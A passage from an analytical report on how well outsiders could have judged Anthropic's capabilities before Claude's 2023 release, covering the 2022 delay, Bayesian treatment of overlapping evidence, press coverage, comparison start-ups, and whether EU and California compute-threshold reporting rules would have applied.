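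The report's case study of private companies covers Anthropic's decision to delay Claude and the document on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, when the report credited Anthropic with restraint.

The delay fits installment costs best, because over the following years Anthropic lost potential customers who had become used to ChatGPT. It fits CSET's general definition less well, because Anthropic had made no public promise about Claude in 2022 and could have released the model the next day without publicly breaking its word.

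Perrigo estimated that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That may be right in hindsight, but how much the decision shows about Anthropic's intentions depends on what it expected to lose. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Meta's BlenderBot flopped, and OpenAI's executives were unsure that ChatGPT was worth releasing. Amodei may have foreseen more than they did, but he probably didn't knowingly give up billions.

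A simple calculation shows how much the other explanations matter. Suppose an observer gives even odds that Anthropic is unusually cautious, and thinks that a cautious company would hold back such a model 80% of the time. If an ordinary company would do so only 10% of the time, learning of the delay raises the probability of caution to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

If an ordinary company of 50 people, with no spare servers and tests still to run, would wait 40% of the time, the figure is only 67%. The inputs are invented, but the second case seems closer to Anthropic's position.

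#### A signal that nobody could see

The calculation assumes that the observer knows about the delay. The public did not know of the delay in 2022, so people could not take the withheld Claude as a sign of caution or capability until March 2023.

Some rivals may have known more. Amodei said in the 2026 interview that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He may have meant that they had seen Claude, or only that they had strong models of their own and understood what was coming. If the accounts from OpenAI are right, its leaders heard of a chatbot and concluded that Anthropic was about to launch it. Anthropic's secrecy may therefore have helped to bring on the race it was meant to prevent, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was holding a model back or preparing to release it.

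Once the story came out, it could still be evidence about the past, because talking about a real sacrifice does not undo it. But readers had to trust Anthropic's claims that the model had existed, that it was good, and that it was held back out of caution. Anthropic also benefited from being believed. Perrigo found that many people in the AI-safety community saw the delay as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. Roose thought Anthropic's concern with safety had helped its image and strengthened its executives' influence with regulators and lawmakers.

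Anthropic could have avoided some of this difficulty by giving dated test results to a university or government office in 2022, on condition that they stayed sealed until the release. Stanford's researchers already had private access to one of Anthropic's models for HELM.

#### Restraint in public

In April 2026, unlike in 2022, Anthropic held back a model publicly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, said the model was too good at hacking for a general release and gave access only to selected partners. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, it also released a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks, so outsiders could read the company's evidence for its restraint at the time. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that in October Amodei cited a four-month delay of Mythos in defence of Anthropic's record.

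When a company publicly holds back a model, it can also be suspected of advertising the model by calling it dangerous. Marcus took this view in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he summed up Anthropic's approach as "scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not at first release its full GPT-2 model. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write that announcement.

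The criticism about seeking publicity may apply to later retellings of the Claude story, but it does not fit the decision to hold the model back. Three of Anthropic's founders had seen in 2019 how much attention a withheld model could attract. In the summer of 2022 they were withholding another, and their small company, which needed staff and investors, could have used the attention. They said nothing about it in public for more than half a year. That silence is some of the better evidence that they did not delay the release for publicity, although it also kept outsiders from learning of the delay.

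#### What the delay predicts

People who credited Anthropic in 2023 for holding Claude back mostly wanted to know how it would behave later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They write that a reputation for restraint makes later promises more believable, but has two weaknesses. A state's position may change so much that its past conduct is no guide to what it will do with far more power. Its aims may also change, because new people take over or the old ones come to want different things. Patell and Guest are writing about states, but companies can change faster than states.

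Anthropic had about 50 employees and no product revenue when it held Claude back. It finished its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), and shareholders now expect profits. Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist behind HELM, told Roose in 2023 that he feared commercial pressure would push the company to release bigger and more dangerous models.

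Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's aims have also changed. Zarkesh describes a company that first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. It disturbed him that Anthropic needed such a strong case before it would risk falling behind. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would now slow down the frontier only if the rest of the industry did so too.

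## What an outsider could have concluded at each date

Before March 2023, several people outside Anthropic published opinions about the company. They could not have known from public sources that it had held back Claude. Their opinions are a useful check on hindsight, because informed readers at the time may have seen a fact that seems telling now as unimportant, or as evidence of something else.

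### What people wrote at the time

Reporters covering the first funding round focused mainly on its size and the split at OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that the $124 million was 6.5 times the average Series A of about $19 million. It also pointed out that OpenAI called itself a "research and deployment" company, while Anthropic called itself a "safety and research" company. A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic did not mean to compete.

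AI Business was more sceptical, but about Anthropic's legal form rather than its ability. A Delaware public benefit corporation must tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit, and nobody audits the claim. AI Business also found that Anthropic had registered in California on 3 February 2021, almost four months before it announced itself. Someone searching the state's company records that spring could have found the name but little else.

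#### The forecast of a "third pole"

In October 2021, the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who publish an annual survey of AI, made the boldest public forecast of the quiet period. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, reported that they expected Anthropic to produce breakthrough results within twelve months, making it "the third pole", beside DeepMind and OpenAI, in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can match people at nearly all valuable mental work.

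The State of AI Report (2021) had two slides on Anthropic, covering its founders, its $124 million in funding and its stated aims. Benaich and Hogarth credited co-founder Tom Brown with the training infrastructure that took OpenAI's models from 1.5 billion parameters to about 170 billion. They cited no Anthropic model because the company had not yet described one.

They also estimated that 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That was the highest share at any of the seven organisations they counted. By that estimate, more than half of a very small company was working on something else, probably building large models.

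#### Explainability and alignment

By the second funding round, the press was instead describing Anthropic as a company working on explainable AI. TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic’s quest for better, more explainable AI attracts $580M* (2022). On the same day, Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, called Anthropic a "Machine Learning Explainability Firm". A month later, Hans (2022), in *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?*, presented the money as a way to find out what goes on inside a "black box" such as GPT-3.

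Anthropic's announcement had given reporters good reason to write about explainability, a real and unusual part of its research, but it had also mentioned large-scale infrastructure and usable systems. SiliconANGLE did cover this, noting that Anthropic was using its work on scaling to find more efficient ways of training models. The article cited OpenAI's supercomputer, which had 10,000 graphics cards, to show how much hardware such work can need.

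People who worried about AI risk knew more about Anthropic than most reporters did, but they also saw it mainly as a safety organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Daniela Amodei, recommended the December 2021 paper in a set of links on alignment research on his blog, Cold Takes.

In the summer of 2022, as Anthropic was finishing the first Claude, Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on a guide to the field for an alignment forum, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They counted some 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, and 20 to 25 alignment staff among DeepMind's more than a thousand employees. They guessed that Anthropic had about 35 technical staff, but marked the figure with a question mark and did not separate capabilities from alignment.

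Thomas, who wrote most of the guide, was not very impressed by the helpful and harmless assistant because he didn't think it addressed the hard parts of alignment. He also guessed that Anthropic's papers on scaling laws would speed up AI development, and asked why the company couldn't share the results privately with safety researchers. He complained that Anthropic might help other developers build stronger models, but did not discuss how strong Anthropic's own models were.

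#### A failed forecast, just before ChatGPT

In the *State of AI Report* of 11 October 2022, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) graded their earlier prediction that Anthropic would publish something "on the level of GPT, Dota, AlphaGo". These are OpenAI's language models, its program for playing the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's Go program. The report graded the prediction "No" and commented "Not yet."

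The grade was fair by the test the two men had set. They had followed Anthropic's research closely enough to describe its work on RLHF, red-teaming and the inner workings of small language models, and none of it had caused anything like the stir over AlphaGo. They had been roughly right about the company, but their test depended on publication, and Anthropic was keeping back much of its capabilities research. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists the prediction as a miss.

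Their 2022 report also has a chart that compares funding for AI safety with funding for AI capabilities. They counted the money raised by Adept, Hugging Face, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Stability and Inflection as capabilities funding, and Anthropic's as safety funding. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, as the report discloses, so ignorance of the company can't explain this. They still classified Anthropic the same way a year later. They had forecast that dedicated alignment organisations would attract more than $100 million, and they counted this forecast as correct because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023, six months after it released Claude.

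In November 2022, when HELM and ChatGPT were released, Anthropic was still a minor name. Fortune (2022) mentioned it in brackets on 22 November as one of the newer research laboratories that Bankman-Fried had funded. Even Bommasani and colleagues, whose summary of HELM drew attention to Anthropic's model, named Adept, Character and Inflection as examples of the next generation of start-ups. However, they were writing about companies that build products on language models, and Anthropic had no product.

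Most of these observers had the right facts, but they classified Anthropic by its purpose, which is poor evidence of a company's ability. Anthropic thought it needed large models to study safety, so being a safety laboratory did not rule out being a leading developer.

### Five dates

The table shows what an outsider could justifiably have concluded at each of five dates, for each sense of frontier capability. The outsider is a diligent reader who had seen the papers and their appendices, and each conclusion rests only on what was public by that date. "Well supported" means a sceptic should have accepted the conclusion, and "probable" means it was more likely than not.

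| Date | Resources | Tested model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | Probable: $124 million and several of the people who led GPT-3 | No evidence | No evidence |
| December 2021 | Probable: Anthropic has now completed a large training run | Somewhat weaker than GPT-3, by the scaling laws then in use | An early prototype that depends on a long prompt |
| End of April 2022 | Well supported: $704 million | About level with GPT-3 by DeepMind's new formula, but behind Chinchilla and PaLM | A working assistant trained with RLHF, of unknown rank |
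| Mid-November 2022 | Well supported, although the main investor has collapsed | Well supported that it is near the frontier: third in a test without Google's and DeepMind's best models | Plausible, still of unknown rank |
| End of February 2023 | Well supported: Google is now an investor and supplier | Well supported: a larger model has appeared since the test | Probable: about level with ChatGPT in testers' comparisons |

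The resources column changes least. An outsider could have concluded in the spring of 2021, more than 21 months before Claude's release, that Anthropic could probably train a leading model. Later evidence mostly removed doubts about whether it could keep paying for the work.

The model column did not improve steadily. In April 2022, DeepMind's formula implied that Anthropic's model had been underrated, but Google announced the much larger PaLM the same month. A reader following the record should have raised their estimate of Anthropic's model but lowered their estimate of its rank.

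The November conclusion rests almost entirely on HELM, the Stanford benchmark. Someone who had read all of Anthropic's papers but missed HELM would have had no good reason to change the April conclusion much. The HELM evidence also depended on Anthropic's choice to take part. If Anthropic had declined, the first strong public evidence of how it compared with its rivals would have been the testers' posts of January 2023.

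Those posts and Scale AI's comparison of 17 January account for most of the change in the last column. They came eight weeks before the release. If Anthropic finished training Claude around the end of August 2022, the first decent public evidence of how good it was came about four and a half months later. An invited tester could have known some weeks sooner.

An outsider with a stricter standard, who counted only the best two or three developers as the frontier, would not have included Anthropic in November 2022, because OpenAI's model scored much higher than Anthropic's on factual tests and Google's PaLM was probably better too.

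### Counting the same evidence twice

Benaich and Hogarth expected great things of Anthropic in 2021 because of its founders and its money. Many readers would have counted the founders, the money and the forecast as three separate reasons for optimism. Under Bayes' rule, treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a conclusion seem much more certain than it is.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. To take account of a signal, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

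new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false).

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that one in twenty ambitious AI start-ups had one of the world's ten best language models in November 2022. The starting odds that any one of them had such a model are then 1 to 19. If 60% of the start-ups with such a model had founders who had led a famous model elsewhere, compared with 10% of the others, the founders' record has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6.

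The table gives invented ratios for the other signals, each of them in two versions.

| Signal | Ratio if considered alone | Ratio given the signals above it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who had led GPT-3 | 6 | 6 |
| $704 million in funding | 5 | 1.5 |
| Forecast of a "third pole" | 3 | 1 |
| Third place in HELM | 8 | 8 |

A careless observer in October 2022, before HELM, would multiply the first three ratios in the middle column:

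1/19 × 6 × 5 × 3 ≈ 4.7, a probability of 83%.

The mistake is that these signals have a common cause. Investors gave Anthropic money largely because of who its founders were, and would probably have done so whether or not the models turned out well. Among start-ups with equally famous founders, large funding might be only one and a half times as common at those with a leading model. The forecast adds nothing at all, since its authors based it on the founders and the funding. (Hogarth may have known more as an investor, but he also had a reason to be hopeful.) The right-hand column gives

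1/19 × 6 × 1.5 × 1 ≈ 0.47, a probability of 32%.

Outsiders who counted the same evidence more than once turned a reasonable suspicion into near-confidence. Press coverage makes this mistake especially easy, because a dozen articles about one funding announcement, and a dozen posts by people who have read them, all repeat the same evidence.

HELM is different because Stanford's researchers ran the model. The founders' fame could affect whether Stanford invited Anthropic, but it couldn't improve the model's answers. Suppose that a start-up with one of the ten best models would have a 40% chance of placing in HELM's top three, and one without such a model a 5% chance, perhaps because the question format happened to suit it. The ratio is 8, and it applies in full:

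0.47 × 8 ≈ 3.8, a probability of 79%.

The careless observer would have reached 97%. The two observers would have disagreed much less after HELM, because one piece of direct evidence can account for most of an estimate. The result still depends on the starting odds. If only one start-up in fifty had a model of that quality, the careful observer's estimate would have been 16% before HELM and 60% after.

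### Other start-ups with famous founders

Other well-funded companies with famous founders offer a rough check on the 32%. Adept, Inflection, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Character had all raised money by the end of 2022 to build large language models or products based on them. The table shows what had happened to them two years later.

| Start-up | Background of its founders | Raised by the end of 2022 | Position at the end of 2024 |
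|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Authors of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models | $65 million | Amazon had hired its leaders and licensed its technology |
| Inflection | A co-founder of DeepMind | $225 million | Microsoft had hired its leaders and most of its staff |
| Cohere | Another author of the transformer paper | About $165 million | Independent, selling models to businesses, but behind the leaders |
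| AI21 Labs | A Stanford professor and well-known Israeli entrepreneurs | About $118 million | Independent, but behind the leaders |
| Character | Google researchers who had built LaMDA | About $43 million | Google had hired its founders and licensed its technology |

Only Anthropic, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a leading model at the end of 2024. An outsider who had picked Anthropic and the other five companies because of their founders and funding would have been right about one of the six.

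Inflection came closest. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders. Adept and Character lost their leaders to larger companies later that year. In each case a larger company hired people who had made the start-up promising, which suggests that a talented team was a real asset but not a secure one.

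By the end of 2022, the five had together raised a little over $600 million, less than Anthropic alone. Still, an observer could not have relied on the size of these sums alone. Inflection raised another $1.3 billion in June 2023, far more than Anthropic had announced before Claude's release, and it was the first of the six to lose its leaders in this way. One investor had also supplied most of Anthropic's money, for reasons that may have had little to do with the company's models.

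Six companies are too few to give a reliable rate, and a company's position in 2024 may differ from its position in 2022. Cohere's largest model was in HELM's top five for accuracy, so Cohere was arguably close to the front in November 2022 and fell back afterwards. Still, HELM predicted the later leader better than funding or reputation did. Stanford tested models from three of the six start-ups, and the start-up whose model ranked highest went on to lead.

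### Would today's reporting rules have helped?

Outsiders in 2022 had to rely on papers, a voluntary benchmark and rumours because no law required Anthropic to disclose what it was training. The European Union and California have since passed laws that impose duties on developers of large models, and both use training compute to decide which models they cover. Whether those laws would have covered the 52-billion-parameter model of December 2021 therefore depends on its training compute, which was 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

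| Rule | Threshold | The December 2021 model | Main duties | Do they apply before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | 1.25 times the threshold | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | No, they begin when the company puts the model on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | One eightieth of the threshold | Notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, for the notification |
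| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | One eight-hundredth of the threshold | Publish a report on each new model | Only just: the report is due before or at deployment |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | One eight-hundredth, and no product revenue | Publish a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |

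The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on which models the Act covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Anthropic's model would have narrowly qualified, but the company would have had to publish a summary of its training data only if it put the model on the market.

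The Act's next threshold is more useful for detecting unreleased models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could in principle reveal a model to the public before its release. But some unreleased models might escape these rules, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a company with no plans to sell in Europe could argue that it owes no notice. Anthropic did not open Claude's chat service to the EU until May 2024.

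None of Anthropic's known models from the quiet period came near that threshold. The second 52-billion-parameter model was trained with about 1/38 of the threshold compute. Even a 175-billion-parameter Claude trained on 850 billion tokens would have used only about 1/11, and Google's PaLM used about 1/4.

#### A threshold scaled to 2022

It may seem unfair to judge a model from 2021 by thresholds that lawmakers chose later, when training runs were much larger. A fairer test scales the threshold down. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the largest model known when the EU was settling its rules in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold was therefore about half of the largest run of its day. Half of PaLM's compute would have been

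2.53 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anthropic's published models and the hypothetical large Claude would still have fallen below the threshold. To cover the second 52-billion-parameter model, lawmakers would have had to set the threshold at about a tenth of PaLM's compute. RLHF, which helped Anthropic's model in HELM, takes little computation compared with the main training run, so a rule based on total compute will underrate a developer that improves its models this way.

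SB 53's most useful provision for this purpose would not have applied to Anthropic for another reason, its lack of revenue. The provision requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whether or not anyone outside can use them. But a developer is "large" only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In 2022 Anthropic had hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and no revenue from customers. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that have not started selling.

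A state official would have learned more from such a summary than the public would, because SB 53 exempts these summaries from California public records requests. That may be a sensible compromise, since a published account of a withheld model could alarm rivals and start the kind of race Anthropic said it feared.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic openly held back Claude Mythos Preview, publishing a 244-page description of the model on 7 April. According to DGI, internal company documents described it as the most capable model Anthropic had developed. Selected partners could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix software weaknesses before other developers had models as good at exploiting them.

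An outsider could read test results for Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, on the day Anthropic announced it, whereas in August 2022 an outsider would not have known that Claude existed. The Mythos Preview results were Anthropic's own and should be read with the same caution as any company's account of its product, but partners who were using the model could contradict them.

The law may explain a small part of the difference. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to defend software, so if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic probably had to publish a report of some kind. But the law requires only a fairly brief report, and the 244 pages Anthropic published went far beyond that.

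If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, as it did with Claude in the summer of 2022, SB 53 would not have required a public report on the model. The state would have received confidential summaries, but the public would again have had to wait for a paper, a benchmark result or a leak.
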